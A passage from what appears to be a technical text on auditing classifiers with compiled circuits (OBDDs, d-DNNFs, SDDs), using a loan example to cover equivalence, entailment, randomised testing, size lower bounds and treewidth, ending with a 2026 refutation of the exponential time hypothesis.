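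But it is #P-hard to count the satisfying inputs of this function in which exactly $k$ features are true. On a d-DNNF, that question is easy. One gives a literal the value $t$ if it is a feature and 1 if it is a negated feature, and then multiplies and adds as usual. For the loan classifier, with missing features included, the result is

$$t+2t^2+2t^3+t^4.$$

One approved combination has a single true feature, two have two, two have three, and one has all four. A small d-DNNF for the odd-number rules would allow the same calculation, so none exists unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

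Weighted counts are hard for this function too. Suppose every feature that the auditor has not fixed is true with probability $q$, independently of the others. The approval rate depends on $q$ and on how many satisfying inputs have each number of true features. An auditor who could compute the rate for enough values of $q$ could find those counts by solving a system of linear equations, but finding them is #P-hard. So the auditor can count exactly how many combinations the classifier approves, but has no efficient way to compute the approval rate for every population with independent features unless all of #P is easy. By the result of Van den Broeck and colleagues, the same is true of SHAP scores.

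*The Limits of Tractable Marginalization* proves that if an idealised computer can compute a function's weighted counts efficiently, then the function has a small circuit of additions and multiplications that computes them. The idealised computer can store and combine exact real numbers in single steps, and it is not known whether the result also holds for ordinary computers.

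## Equivalence: comparing two versions and checking a model against a rule

Lenders retrain their classifiers, and an auditor who has examined one version needs to know what the next one changes. Suppose the bank reacts to the findings about group membership by deleting "and G" from its formula. The revised classifier is

h = (not-D and I) or (D and E).

It approves eight of the sixteen combinations, while the original, f, approves six. Equal counts would not have shown that the two agree. A classifier that uses only income and one that uses only the job both approve eight combinations, but they disagree on eight of the sixteen.

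### Audit questions as comparisons

Many audit questions compare two functions. Some ask whether the two are equivalent, and others ask whether one entails the other.

| Audit question | Comparison | Answer for the loan classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Does the deployed model h decide exactly like f, which the auditor examined? | Is h equivalent to f? | No |
| Does the update refuse anyone the old version approved? | Does f entail h? | No, because f entails h |
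| Does the update approve anyone the old version refused? | Does h entail f? | Yes, past defaulters with a job outside the group |
| Does group membership matter? | Is the classifier with G true equivalent to the classifier with G false? | Yes in f, no in h |
| Can a sufficient income ever cost someone a loan? | Does the classifier with I false entail the classifier with I true? | No |
| Can a past default ever help someone get a loan? | Does the classifier with D true entail the classifier with D false? | Yes |

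The last two questions concern monotonicity, which means that changing a feature in one direction can only help. With a past default, f reduces to (E and G), and without one it reduces to I. Neither formula entails the other, so f is not monotone in D. A group member with a job but an insufficient income gets a loan only after defaulting on an earlier one. The update removes the effect of group membership but extends this fault to everyone with a job and an insufficient income. For a numerical feature that the compiler has split into intervals, one entailment test for each pair of neighbouring intervals is enough to check monotonicity.

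Before comparing two versions, the auditor should join both with the rule that excludes impossible inputs, so that differences on those inputs don't count.

### OBDDs with the same order

A program can reduce an OBDD to its smallest form by merging nodes that test the same feature and have the same branches, and removing any node whose two branches lead to the same place. When neither step is possible any more, every node represents a different function of the remaining features. For a given order, the function therefore determines the reduced diagram, and two OBDDs are equivalent if and only if their reduced forms match. With the order D, I, E, G, the reduced diagram for f has four test nodes and the one for h has three, so f and h are not equivalent.

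Entailment requires following both diagrams at the same time. The program records each pair of positions that some applicant can reach:

| Position in f | Position in h | If the tested feature is true | If it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| test of D | test of D | test of E in both | test of I in both |
| test of I | test of I | yes in both | no in both |
| test of E | test of E | test of G in f, yes in h | no in both |
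| test of G | yes | yes in both | no in f, yes in h |

No path ends with "yes" in f and "no" in h, so f entails h. But one path ends with "no" in f and "yes" in h, so h does not entail f. The applicants on that path, who have a past default and a job and are outside the group, are the ones whose decision changes. The number of pairs is at most the product of the diagrams' sizes.

A unique smallest form also makes it possible to learn a diagram by asking questions. Capelli and colleagues describe an algorithm that does this for a TDD with a known variable tree. It runs the hidden function on chosen inputs and occasionally proposes a diagram, which someone must confirm or refute with a counterexample. The number of questions is polynomial in the size of the smallest TDD. Running a neural network on chosen inputs is easy, but confirming that a diagram matches the network is coNP-complete. The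 same obstacle arises when checking a compiled circuit against its source model.

### OBDDs with different orders

Suppose a second developer compiles f with I before D, which gives five test nodes instead of four. To check that the two diagrams are equivalent, a program can follow the five-node diagram from the root and condition the other diagram on the values along each path. Two paths lead to the test of E, one for defaulters with a sufficient income and one for defaulters without. Conditioning the other diagram on either pair of values leaves (E and G), so the diagrams agree so far. Different results would mean that the diagrams are not equivalent, because in the five-node diagram the outcome after the test of E doesn't depend on which path led there. The program therefore needs to store only one conditioned diagram per node, and these diagrams are easy to compare because they all have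 the same order.

This method does not work for entailment. If f entails another function, that function may still behave differently on two paths that meet in f's diagram, so the program would have to keep track of the paths separately. Darwiche and Marquis classify the problem as coNP-complete. To see why it is hard, take any CNF and give every occurrence of a feature its own copy. The CNF of the loan classifier becomes

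(D₁ or I) and (not-D₂ or E) and (not-D₃ or G).

An OBDD that reads these features clause by clause is small, because it can check one clause at a time. Another small OBDD, which reads the copies feature by feature, can check that all copies of a feature have the same value. An input that satisfies both diagrams corresponds to a satisfying assignment of the original CNF, so testing whether every input that satisfies the first diagram violates the second would solve SAT. One could rebuild one diagram in the other's order, but this might make it exponentially larger.

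### A randomised test for d-DNNFs

A d-DNNF has no fixed order and no known unique form that is easy to compute. Equivalence of d-DNNFs is in coNP, because a single input on which two circuits give different decisions proves that they are not equivalent. In 2002, Darwiche and Marquis had neither a polynomial-time algorithm for equivalence nor a proof of hardness, but they pointed to a fast randomised test, which Blum, Chandra and Wegman had published for FBDDs in 1980 and Darwiche and Huang had extended to d-DNNFs.

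The test treats each circuit as a polynomial. If a feature X has the value $x$, the literal X has the value $x$ and not-X has the value $1-x$. AND gates multiply and OR gates add, as in counting. For the two loan classifiers this gives

$$p_f=(1-d)\,i+d\,e\,g,\qquad p_h=(1-d)\,i+d\,e,\qquad p_h-p_f=d\,e\,(1-g).$$

When every variable is 0 or 1, the polynomial equals the classifier's decision. No variable has a power above one, so the polynomial's values at all such inputs determine it completely. Two d-DNNFs are therefore equivalent exactly when their polynomials are the same.

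The polynomials could have exponentially many terms when written out, but evaluating them at one point takes a single pass through each circuit. The test assigns each feature a random whole number from 0 to $q-1$, where $q$ is a large prime, and calculates modulo $q$. For example, with $q=101$ and the values $d=5$, $i=7$, $e=3$ and $g=10$, the polynomial for f gives −28 + 150 = 122, which is 21 modulo 101. The polynomial for h gives −28 + 15 = −13, which is 88 modulo 101. The results differ, so the classifiers are not equivalent.

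Different results are always proof of a difference, but equal results may be a coincidence. In the example, the polynomials agree only if $d$ or $e$ is 0 or $g$ is 1, which happens with a probability of about 3%. In general, the test misses a difference between two circuits on $n$ features with probability at most

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{q}\right)^{n}\le\frac{n}{q}.$$

With 30 features and $q=2^{31}-1$, this is about one in 70 million, and repeating the test with new random numbers reduces it further.

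The bound holds even if the versions disagree on only one of a billion possible applicants. Testing ten thousand random applicants would have less than a 0.001% chance of revealing such a difference. But the polynomials then differ by a product of 30 factors, each of the form $x$ or $1-x$. This product is zero only if a factor is zero, which is very unlikely when the values come from a large range.

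The auditor can find an applicant whose decision changes by fixing the features one at a time, always choosing a value for which the two conditioned circuits still differ. For f and h, fixing D to false makes the circuits equal, so the auditor sets D to true. Income can take either value, but E must be true and G false. Running both classifiers on this applicant confirms the difference.

A regulator could also use the test to recognise a classifier it has already examined. It would store a random point and the approved circuit's value there, then evaluate the compiled version of the deployed model at the same point. This value depends only on the model's decisions, so it stays the same when the developer reorganises the model file, whereas an ordinary checksum of the file would change. The point has to stay secret, because a supplier who knew it could look for a different classifier with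 the same value.

The test also requires both circuits to be deterministic. The redundant term (I and E and G) does not change f's decisions, but it adds $i\,e\,g$ to the polynomial, so the test would report a difference between two equivalent circuits.

### Is exact equivalence of d-DNNFs hard?

The randomised test makes it very unlikely that anyone will prove equivalence of d-DNNFs coNP-hard, because such a proof would give every NP problem a fast randomised algorithm and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. *Testing Probabilistic Circuits* (2021) uses the same implication to show that CNFs, DNFs and DNNFs probably have no such test. For example, comparing a DNF with the constant "true" means checking whether the DNF approves everyone, which is coNP-complete.

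Darwiche and Marquis did not expect a polynomial-time algorithm without randomness soon, because researchers had already studied the problem intensively for FBDDs. The problem still seems to be open for unrestricted d-DNNFs. Many theorists believe that any problem solvable in polynomial time with randomness can also be solved in polynomial time without it, in which case such an algorithm exists but nobody has found it. An auditor who can accept an error probability of one in 70 million can use the randomized test instead.

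### Which way did the decisions change?

Entailment between two d-DNNFs is coNP-complete, because it is already coNP-complete for OBDDs with different variable orders, which are d-DNNFs. An auditor can quickly check whether an update changes any decision, but may therefore be unable to check whether it denies a loan to anyone the old version would have approved.

The same applies to questions about a single feature of one classifier. Take any two d-DNNFs α and β that do not mention X, and join them into

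(X and α) or (not-X and β).

Darwiche and Marquis use this circuit in a proof about forgetting. It is also a d-DNNF, and X has no effect on its decisions exactly when α and β are equivalent. Changing X from false to true never turns an approval into a denial exactly when β entails α. We can therefore use the randomised test to check whether a protected feature matters in a d-DNNF, but checking monotonicity is coNP-complete. Both questions are easy for an OBDD with any variable order, because setting the feature to true and to false gives two diagrams with the same order.

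### Checking a classifier against a policy

How a policy is written can make a model much easier to check against it. If the policy lists requirements for approval, it is a CNF, and the auditor can check it clause by clause on a model compiled into a DNNF. If it lists conditions that each guarantee a loan, it is a DNF, and the auditor can run one implicant query per condition on a d-DNNF.

Darwiche and Marquis point out that clause tests can establish equivalence. If both versions are CNFs, the auditor compiles each one and checks that it entails every clause of the other. Compiling to DNNF is enough for this, although testing two arbitrary DNNFs for equivalence is coNP-complete. The revised loan classifier h has the CNF (D or I) and (not-D or E), and f entails both clauses. But h does not entail f's clause (not-D or G), because setting D to true and G to false reduces h to E, which is satisfiable.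 The method requires CNFs that mention only features, so it does not work directly on the encodings of random forests, whose clauses also contain variables for the trees' votes.

A complicated rule is still easy to check if it mentions few features. Suppose a policy requires every approved applicant to meet at least two of three conditions: sufficient income, a job and a clean record. Of the eight combinations of these features, four break the rule. The auditor fixes each of the four in the circuit and checks whether any approval remains. For three of the combinations, no approval remains. The fourth is an applicant with a job, a past default and an insufficient income. For such applicants f reduces to G, so it approves group members and breaks the rule. The revised classifier h also breaks the rule, because it approves all such applicants, whether or not they belong to the group.

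A rule on $k$ features takes at most $2^k$ such checks, or 1,024 for ten features. Enforcing the rule on a d-DNNF by splitting the rule into mutually exclusive cases, as with the two-literal rule on age, may make the circuit up to about $2^k$ times larger.

### Counting the decisions that change

If two versions differ, the auditor will usually want to know on how many inputs. Let #f be the number of inputs that f approves. The number of inputs on which f and h disagree is

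$$\#f+\#h-2\,\#(f\wedge h).$$

Since f entails h, h approves all six inputs that f approves, and the formula gives 6 + 8 − 12 = 2. Subtracting #(f∧h) from each count separately gives the direction of the changes, with #h − #(f∧h) = 2 new approvals and #f − #(f∧h) = 0 new refusals.

Joining the two versions and counting the inputs that satisfy both take polynomial time for OBDDs with the same variable order, and for SDDs, TDDs and structured d-DNNFs with the same variable tree. For other d-DNNFs, this count is hard to compute because it would show whether any input satisfies both circuits, which is itself hard to decide.

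| How the two versions are compiled | Equivalence | Entailment | Counting changed decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OBDDs with the same order | P | P | P |
| SDDs, TDDs or structured d-DNNFs with the same tree | P | P | P |
| OBDDs with different orders | P | coNP-complete | NP-hard |
| Other d-DNNFs, including FBDDs | fast randomised test | coNP-complete | NP-hard |
| DNNFs | coNP-complete | coNP-complete | NP-hard |

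If the features are independent, the polynomials from the randomised test also give the update's effect on the approval rate. In the earlier population, 20% of applicants have a past default, 70% have a job and 10% belong to the group. The difference $d\,e\,(1-g)$ is 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.126, so the update raises the approval rate from 49.4% to 62%. This change in the rate is easy to compute for any two d-DNNFs. Here it equals the share of changed decisions, but only because the update refuses no one who was previously approved. Otherwise, new approvals and new refusals would offset each other in the rate.

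When an exact count is too hard, the auditor can run both versions on random inputs and estimate how often they disagree. If the versions approve only about one combination in a million, this will probably miss their differences, because both refuse nearly every random input. *Testing Probabilistic Circuits* avoids this problem by sampling from the satisfying inputs of one circuit and comparing each sample's probability under the two circuits. For the loan classifiers, an approved input has probability 1/6 under f and 1/8 under h if all approved inputs are equally likely. The distance between the two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of inputs. Here it is 1/4, because the two new approvals have a total probability of 1/4 under h and 0 under f. On d-DNNFs, the test can determine in polynomial time, with high probability, whether this distance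 is below one chosen threshold or above a higher one.

Joining circuits with the same tree also helps to check determinism, which exact counts and the randomised test both depend on. In *Proof Systems Based on Structured Circuits* (2026), Berkholz and Micun work from the literals up, join the two inputs of each OR gate with AND, and test whether the result is satisfiable. If it is unsatisfiable at every OR gate, the circuit is deterministic. This check takes polynomial time for a structured circuit but is coNP-complete for an unrestricted DNNF.

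### Circuits for refusals

An auditor may want a circuit for the refusals as well as the approvals, for example to combine it with further rules. OBDDs and SDDs are easy to negate, but structured d-DNNFs are not. To prove this, Vinall-Smeeth divides the features into two blocks and considers *rectangles*, which are sets of inputs formed by selecting some values for each block and taking every combination of them. If D and I are in one block and E and G in the other, the approvals of f form two rectangles. The first contains all applicants with a clean record and a sufficient income, whatever their values of E and G. The second contains all applicants with a past default, a job and group membership, whether or not their income is sufficient.

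A structured d-DNNF of size $s$ divides the approvals into at most $s$ non-overlapping rectangles for at least one balanced split of the features, meaning one in which each block contains at least a third of them. Vinall-Smeeth starts from a function whose approvals take roughly $2^k$ terms, but whose refusals take roughly $2^{k^2}$ rectangles to cover for one particular split. If $k$ is 10, that is about a thousand terms and $10^{30}$ rectangles. The proof then adds copies of the features and ways of permuting them, so that every balanced split requires at least as many rectangles as the original one. Even a structured DNNF, which doesn't have to be deterministic, must therefore be very large to represent the refusals.

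An auditor can still compare two structured d-DNNFs by subtracting counts instead of negating a circuit. Onaka, Nakamura and colleagues build subtraction into the circuit itself in *An And-Sum Circuit with Signed Edges That Is More Succinct than SDD* (2025). Their circuits follow a variable tree but replace OR gates with gates that add or subtract their inputs, provided that the result is always 0 or 1. For instance, (I or E), whose conditions overlap, becomes I + E − (I and E). Negating any circuit means subtracting it from 1, which takes constant time.

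These circuits support all the queries and transformations that SDDs support in polynomial time. If two of them have the same tree, joining them, comparing them and testing entailment take time at most proportional to the product of their sizes. They are strictly more succinct than structured d-DNNFs, and hence than SDDs. Onaka and colleagues conclude that their language avoids the usual trade-off relative to these two, since it is more compact without losing any of the map's operations.

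Nobody knows whether unrestricted d-DNNFs can be negated in polynomial time. Darwiche and Marquis left the question open in 2002, and Vinall-Smeeth still describes it as open. Different parts of such a circuit can divide the features in different ways, so a proof would have to handle many divisions at once. Vinall-Smeeth calls adapting the method to this case daunting.

The circuits that search-based compilers produce avoid the problem if each of their OR gates branches on a single feature. To negate such an OR gate, one keeps the test and negates both branches. To negate an AND gate with inputs α and β, one writes not-α or (α and not-β), which is both deterministic and decomposable. For the loan classifier this gives

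(not-D and not-I) or (D and (not-E or (E and not-G))),

a d-DNNF for the ten refused inputs. The result is at most a few times larger than the original, so an auditor with a decision-DNNF can examine refusals as easily as approvals.

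## Limits on the size of compiled representations

A compiled classifier is useful only if its circuit is small enough to build. For some classifiers it cannot be. When people call an audit question "intractable in principle", they may mean any of three things:

| Kind of limit | What it rules out | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Hardness of a single question | A polynomial-time algorithm that answers the question for every classifier of a certain type | P ≠ NP |
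| Non-compilability | A polynomial-size compiled form, in any language, on which a whole family of questions takes polynomial time | The polynomial hierarchy does not collapse |
| Size bound for one language | A polynomial-size representation in that language, for example as a DNNF | Nothing |

NP-hardness does not rule out compilation, because a compiler can do the hard part of the work before any questions are asked. A non-compilability result applies to every possible language, even if the compiler has unlimited time. Proving a lower bound on size in one language requires no unproved assumption, but the same classifier may still have a small representation in another language.

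### One formula that contains every 3-SAT problem

No language has both small circuits for all formulas and a fast test for clausal entailment, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. The argument goes back to Bart Selman and Henry Kautz. Marco Cadoli, Francesco Donini and colleagues later developed it into a general theory of preprocessing.

It uses a formula with switches. Suppose a bank offers several loan products, each of which imposes some of the three clauses in the loan classifier's CNF. We give each clause a feature, R₁, R₂ or R₃, that is true if the product imposes that clause:

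(not-R₁ or D or I) and (not-R₂ or not-D or E) and (not-R₃ or not-D or G).

When a switch is off, its clause is true for everyone and has no effect. With all three switches on, the formula is the original classifier f. With only R₃ off, it is the revised classifier h, which ignores group membership.

Now suppose there is a switch for every possible clause with three literals. With $n$ applicant features, there are $8\binom{n}{3}$ such clauses, because there are $\binom{n}{3}$ ways to choose three features and eight ways to choose which of them to negate. For 30 features, that makes 32,480 clauses. The length of the resulting formula $F_n$ grows only like $n^3$.

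Every 3-SAT problem on these features is a selection $S$ of the clauses, so it corresponds to a setting of the switches. The problem has no satisfying input exactly when

$$F_n\models\bigvee_{i\in S}\neg R_i.$$

This follows from the usual entailment test, which sets all the switches in $S$ to true. The other switches can be set to false, so the remaining formula is satisfiable if and only if the 3-SAT problem is.

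If every $F_n$ had a polynomial-size compiled form with a polynomial-time test for clausal entailment, we could solve any 3-SAT problem in polynomial time by taking the compiled form for the right $n$ and testing a single clause. The time needed to produce the compiled forms would not matter. This would place 3-SAT, and therefore all of NP, in P/poly, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time with the help of a polynomial-length text that depends only on the length of the input. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton proved in 1980 that if NP were contained in P/poly, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level.

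The translation from CNFs to neural networks extends this result to trained classifiers. The clause with R₃ becomes a neuron that computes G − D − R₃ + 1. When R₃ is on, the total is G − D, as in the network for the original loan classifier. When R₃ is off, the total is never negative, so the neuron always outputs 1. For 30 applicant features, the whole network has 32,510 inputs, 32,480 hidden neurons and one output neuron.

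An auditor might fix the switches and ask whether anyone can get that product. Unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, no polynomial-size compiled form of these networks lets the auditor answer all such questions in polynomial time. The same limit applies to random forests whose trees test at most four features and to decision lists with at most four conditions per rule, because the same formula translates into both.

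Negating $F_n$ gives a DNF for the refusals. Once the auditor fixes the switches, this DNF is true for everyone exactly when the 3-SAT problem has no satisfying input. Since d-DNNFs can be tested for validity quickly, polynomial-size d-DNNFs for all DNFs would also collapse the polynomial hierarchy. This is why the step from DNNF to d-DNNF in Darwiche and Marquis's ranking depended on the assumption that the hierarchy does not collapse.

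### When a table of answers is enough

The argument works only because the compiled form has to answer so many questions. With 32,480 switches, there are $2^{32480}$ possible products. If the bank offers only 1,000 of them, an auditor can determine once, for each product, whether anyone can get it, and store the answers in 1,000 bits. The answer to one yes/no question about a fixed classifier fits in one bit, however hard it was to find. A claim that a model is impossible to compile should therefore specify which questions the compiled form has to answer.

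For some audits, a table of answers is a reasonable compiled form. Suppose a regulator cares only about rules that are clauses with three literals. Over 30 features there are 32,480 such clauses, so the answers for one classifier fit in 4,060 bytes. Filling the table may take 32,480 hard computations, but the auditor can then look up each answer. If the clauses can have any length, the table needs $3^{30}$ entries, about 200 trillion, because each feature can appear unnegated, appear negated or be absent.

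Non-compilability also concerns how sizes grow as $n$ increases. It gives no minimum size for any particular network.

### Covering the approvals with rectangles

One can prove without any assumption that a function has no small DNNF by counting rectangles. A rectangle, as in Vinall-Smeeth's proof about negation, is a set of inputs that pairs selected values for one block of features with selected values for another in every possible way. *Knowledge Compilation Meets Communication Complexity* (Bova, Capelli and colleagues, 2016) showed that a DNNF with $s$ gates gives at most $s$ rectangles that together cover exactly its satisfying inputs. A function that needs a million rectangles therefore has no DNNF with fewer than a million gates.

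Each rectangle comes from a gate. When a circuit returns "yes" for an applicant, some of its gates form a tree that proves the answer. The tree starts at the output and includes one true input of each OR gate it reaches and all inputs of each AND gate it reaches. In a decomposable circuit, no feature occurs twice in such a tree.

If two applicants' trees both pass through a gate $g$, we can replace the part of the second tree below $g$ with the corresponding part of the first. The result is also a valid tree, so an applicant who matches the first applicant on the features below $g$ and the second on all other features must also get a "yes". The applicants whose trees pass through $g$ therefore form a rectangle, with the features below $g$ in one block and the remaining features in the other.

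In the loan circuit, the left AND gate gives the rectangle of all applicants with a clean record and sufficient income. If we build the right branch from two-input gates, as D and (E and G), the gate for (E and G) gives a rectangle with the other two approved inputs.

Bova and colleagues use balanced rectangles, which have at least a third of the features in each block. Without this condition, the output gate alone would give one rectangle with all the features in the same block, which gives no lower bound on the circuit's size. They descend from the output until they reach a gate with between one third and two thirds of the features below it, and record its rectangle. Then they replace the gate with "false", simplify the circuit and start again, until no satisfying input remains. Each round removes at least one gate, so there are no more rectangles than gates. In a d-DNNF, each satisfying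 input has only one tree, so removing a gate removes exactly the inputs in its rectangle, and the rectangles do not overlap.

This connects circuits to communication complexity, the study of how many bits two people must exchange to compute a function when each knows only part of the input. Researchers in that field had already proved that many functions need a large number of rectangles, and Bova and colleagues could use those results to prove lower bounds on circuit size.

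For a small example, suppose a lender flags a joint application if both applicants have the same kind of debt. With two kinds of debt, the classifier is (X₁ and Y₁) or (X₂ and Y₂), where the X features describe the first applicant and the Y features the second. In this table, 1 means that the lender flags the application:

| First applicant's debts | Second has none | Second has kind 1 | Second has kind 2 | Second has both |
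|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kind 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Kind 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If rectangles may overlap, two are enough, one for each kind of debt, and both contain the bottom right cell. Without overlap, it takes three. The table has rank 3, since its last three rows are linearly independent. A rectangle, written as a table of zeros and ones, has rank 1, because all its non-zero rows are the same. Rectangles that don't overlap add up to the whole table, and the rank of a sum is at most the sum of the ranks, so at least three are needed.

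With $n$ kinds of debt, the rank is $2^n-1$. Bova and colleagues conclude that a structured d-DNNF for this function has at least $2^n-1$ gates if its variable tree keeps all the X features together in one subtree. This confirmed a 2010 conjecture by Pipatsrisawat and Darwiche. For 20 kinds of debt, the circuit needs more than a million gates, although the formula has only 20 terms.

The variable tree causes the problem here, because an OBDD that tests each X feature next to its Y counterpart needs only 40 test nodes. A proof that a function has no small d-DNNF of any kind has to consider every balanced split of the features and allow for covers whose rectangles use different splits.

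### The cost of determinism

In 2003, Martin Sauerhoff studied a function for which all such covers are large if the rectangles may not overlap. Its features form an $n \times n$ grid. A row or column is "regular" if the number of true features in it is divisible by three. The function returns "yes" if the number of regular rows or the number of regular columns is odd.

This function has a small DNNF. One OBDD tests the rows by reading the grid row by row. It tracks only the current row's count modulo 3 and whether the number of regular rows so far is odd or even, so it needs at most six nodes per feature. A second OBDD tests the columns in the same way, reading the grid column by column, and an OR gate joins the two. For a 30 by 30 grid, this takes at most 10,800 test nodes.

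The OR gate is not deterministic, because some inputs pass both tests. To avoid counting those inputs twice, a circuit would have to combine the two tests, and no single order of the features suits both. Sauerhoff proved that every cover of the function by balanced, non-overlapping rectangles has size $2^{\Omega(n)}$, where $\Omega(n)$ means at least a fixed multiple of $n$. A theorem by Bova and colleagues implies that every d-DNNF for the function is at least this large.

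The gap between DNNF and d-DNNF in the ranking therefore no longer depends on an unproven assumption. An auditor who has a DNNF and wants to know how often a decision occurs, rather than whether it can occur, may need an exponentially larger d-DNNF, even if P equals NP. For some functions, d-DNNFs are exponentially large even when they are allowed to err on a small share of inputs. However, Sauerhoff's function cannot be written as a short DNF, and in 2016 Bova and colleagues still listed as open whether one can prove the same gap for DNFs without an assumption.

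### Rules on a well-connected network

Other functions have no small DNNF, deterministic or not. Suppose a bank clears a group of linked accounts if, for every link, at least one of the two accounts has a verified owner. Each account is a feature, and each link gives a clause such as (A or B). In a 2014 paper, Bova and colleagues applied such clauses to *expanders*, the sparse but well-connected networks mentioned earlier. In these networks, each account has at most three links, so $n$ accounts have at most $1.5n$ clauses. But any set of $k \le n/2$ accounts is linked to at least $ck$ accounts outside the set, for some fixed $c>0$.

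Their proof shows that each satisfying input must pass through a bottleneck in the circuit:

1. The clauses contain no negations, so replacing every negated literal in the DNNF with "true" does not change the function. Each proof tree then lists accounts whose verification is enough to clear the group.
2. Every tree passes through a gate with between a quarter and a half of all accounts below it.
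3. Because the network is an expander, at least $cn/18$ links connect an account A below this gate to an account B elsewhere, and no two of these links share an account. For each link, either all trees through the gate contain A or all of them contain B. Otherwise one could combine the lower part of a tree without A with the upper part of a tree without B, and the circuit would clear a group in which neither account is verified.
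4. Every input that passes through the gate must therefore have the same $cn/18$ or more accounts verified. Few satisfying inputs do, so the circuit needs many such gates.

The last step is to count satisfying inputs. Any satisfying input in which account A is verified can be turned into another by making A unverified and verifying all its neighbours. At most eight inputs lead to the same result, because A has at most three neighbours and each was either verified or not. So at most 8/9 of all satisfying inputs have A verified. Each further account on the list multiplies the share by at most 8/9, so a single gate covers at most $(8/9)^{cn/18}$ of the satisfying inputs. The circuit therefore has at least $(9/8)^{cn/18}$ bottleneck gates, and the smallest DNNF has at least half as many connections.

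This bound is exponential, but its base is close to 1. Even with $c=1$, the largest value the definition allows, it guarantees only about 350 connections for 1,000 accounts, fewer than the number of clauses in a typical CNF of this kind. For 10,000 accounts, it guarantees about $10^{28}$. The smallest DNNFs may be much larger than the bound, but the theorem is of little use for a classifier with a few dozen features.

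The rectangle method gives a similar result with much less work. Let the features be the $n(n-1)/2$ possible links among $n$ accounts, and suppose the bank has a list of forbidden triangles, sets of three accounts that must not all be linked to each other. Each triangle gives one clause with three literals. Stasys Jukna and Georg Schnitger proved in 2002 that for every $n$ there is a list of $O(n^2)$ triangles for which any balanced cover needs $2^{\Omega(n^2)}$ rectangles, even if they overlap. Bova and colleagues concluded in 2016 that the DNNFs for these CNFs grow exponentially with the number of features.

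A compiler can also need to build large circuits when the final result is tiny. In *Proof Systems Based on Structured Circuits*, Berkholz and Micun give a method that turns certain satisfiable CNFs without small structured d-DNNFs into unsatisfiable CNFs. Each resulting CNF compiles to just "false", but a compiler that starts from the clauses and joins structured d-DNNFs step by step must still build very large circuits to reach that result.

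### Loosely connected formulas

Expander formulas are hard to compile because every large part of the network has many links to the rest. *Treewidth* measures how strongly the parts of a formula depend on each other. It is defined using trees whose nodes are groups of features, called bags. Each clause must have all its features together in at least one bag, and the bags containing any given feature must form a connected part of the tree. The width of such a tree is the size of its largest bag minus one, and the formula's treewidth is the smallest width possible.

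The loan classifier's CNF has treewidth 1, because the bags {D, I}, {D, E} and {D, G} can form a row. A chain of clauses such as (X₁ or X₂) and (X₂ or X₃) and (X₃ or X₄) also has treewidth 1, however long it is. The treewidth of expanders grows in proportion to the number of features.

Low treewidth guarantees a small compiled form. Amarilli, Capelli and colleagues (2018), in *Connecting Knowledge Compilation Classes and Width Parameters*, give a compiler that turns any circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates into a structured d-DNNF. The bags of a circuit's tree decomposition contain gates, and any two connected gates must appear together in some bag. The compiler works through the tree from the bottom up. In each bag it considers every combination of gate values, at most $2^{k+1}$ for width $k$. It also records which of these values it has already confirmed from the gates' inputs.

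The running time is proportional to the size of the original circuit times a factor that is exponential in $k$ alone. The size of the result is proportional to the number of features times a similar factor. Bova and Szeider had earlier proved a size bound with a doubly exponential factor, but had not bounded the time needed to build the circuit. For $k=5$, $2^k$ is 32 and $2^{2^k}$ is about 4 billion.

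Finding the treewidth exactly is NP-hard, so Amarilli and colleagues use an algorithm that finds a tree of width at most $5k+4$ in time linear in the number of features and exponential in $k$.

For some CNFs, low treewidth is also necessary. Amarilli and colleagues prove that if a CNF has no negations, and both the length of its clauses and the number of clauses per feature stay below a fixed limit, its smallest DNNF has size $2^{\Omega(k)}$, where $k$ is the treewidth. Most earlier bounds covered only specially chosen families, but this one applies to every CNF that meets the conditions. An auditor can therefore use treewidth to judge whether such a rule set is worth compiling. For OBDDs, the corresponding measure is *pathwidth*, for which the bags must form a line.

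Lower bounds based on treewidth need these conditions because a CNF with high treewidth can still have a small compiled representation. A single clause with 1,000 features has treewidth 999, yet an OBDD can represent it with 1,000 test nodes. Adding the clauses (A) and (not-A) to any CNF, whatever its treewidth, makes it equivalent to "false", which needs no test nodes.

Neural networks usually have high treewidth. If each of 256 features is an input to each of 200 hidden neurons, the treewidth is at least 200, so the guarantee for compilation includes a factor of around $2^{200}$. The network could still have a small circuit, because the lower bound covers only the restricted CNFs. It might compute a function much simpler than its structure, as did the forest of 100 trees that Ji and Darwiche compiled into 39 nodes.

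### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-hardness rules out polynomial time if P differs from NP, but it allows a running time such as $2^{\sqrt n}$, which grows much more slowly than $2^n$. To prove stronger limits, researchers often assumed the exponential time hypothesis. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026, and Anthropic published its own refutation at almost the same time. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a deterministic algorithm. The notation $2^{o(n)}$ means that the exponent eventually falls below any fixed multiple of $n$, however small. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October without human input.

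Both results have computer-checked proofs in Lean, and simpler proofs soon followed. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reports that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass found a self-contained 18-page proof. According to *Implications of Sub-Exponential Counting for Quantum Advantage* (2026), both companies' algorithms count the satisfying inputs of a CNF with at most $k$ literals per clause in $2^{o(n)}$ time, for every fixed $k$.

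The refutation affects only results that depended on the hypothesis or on its stronger version, SETH, which is also false:

| Statement | What it depends on | Status |
|---|---|---|
| No polynomial-time algorithm can decide for every neural network whether it ever returns "yes" | P ≠ NP | unchanged |
| No polynomial-time algorithm can count the satisfying inputs of every CNF | P ≠ NP | unchanged |
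| No language has both small circuits for all formulas and fast clausal entailment | The polynomial hierarchy does not collapse | unchanged |
| The CNFs built from expanders have no small DNNFs | nothing | unchanged |
| Every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some $c>0$ | this is the hypothesis itself | false |
| No algorithm finds $k$ mutually linked nodes among $n$ in time $f(k)\,n^{o(k)}$, for any computable $f$ | the exponential time hypothesis | no longer supported |

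The last statement may still be true. Computational Complexity points out that the failure of the two hypotheses does not make their consequences false, and that the new algorithm does not work for NP problems in general. For example, it gives no new result for subset sum, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Testing whether group membership ever matters in a scoring formula with long weights involves subset sum, so the refutation doesn't make that test faster.

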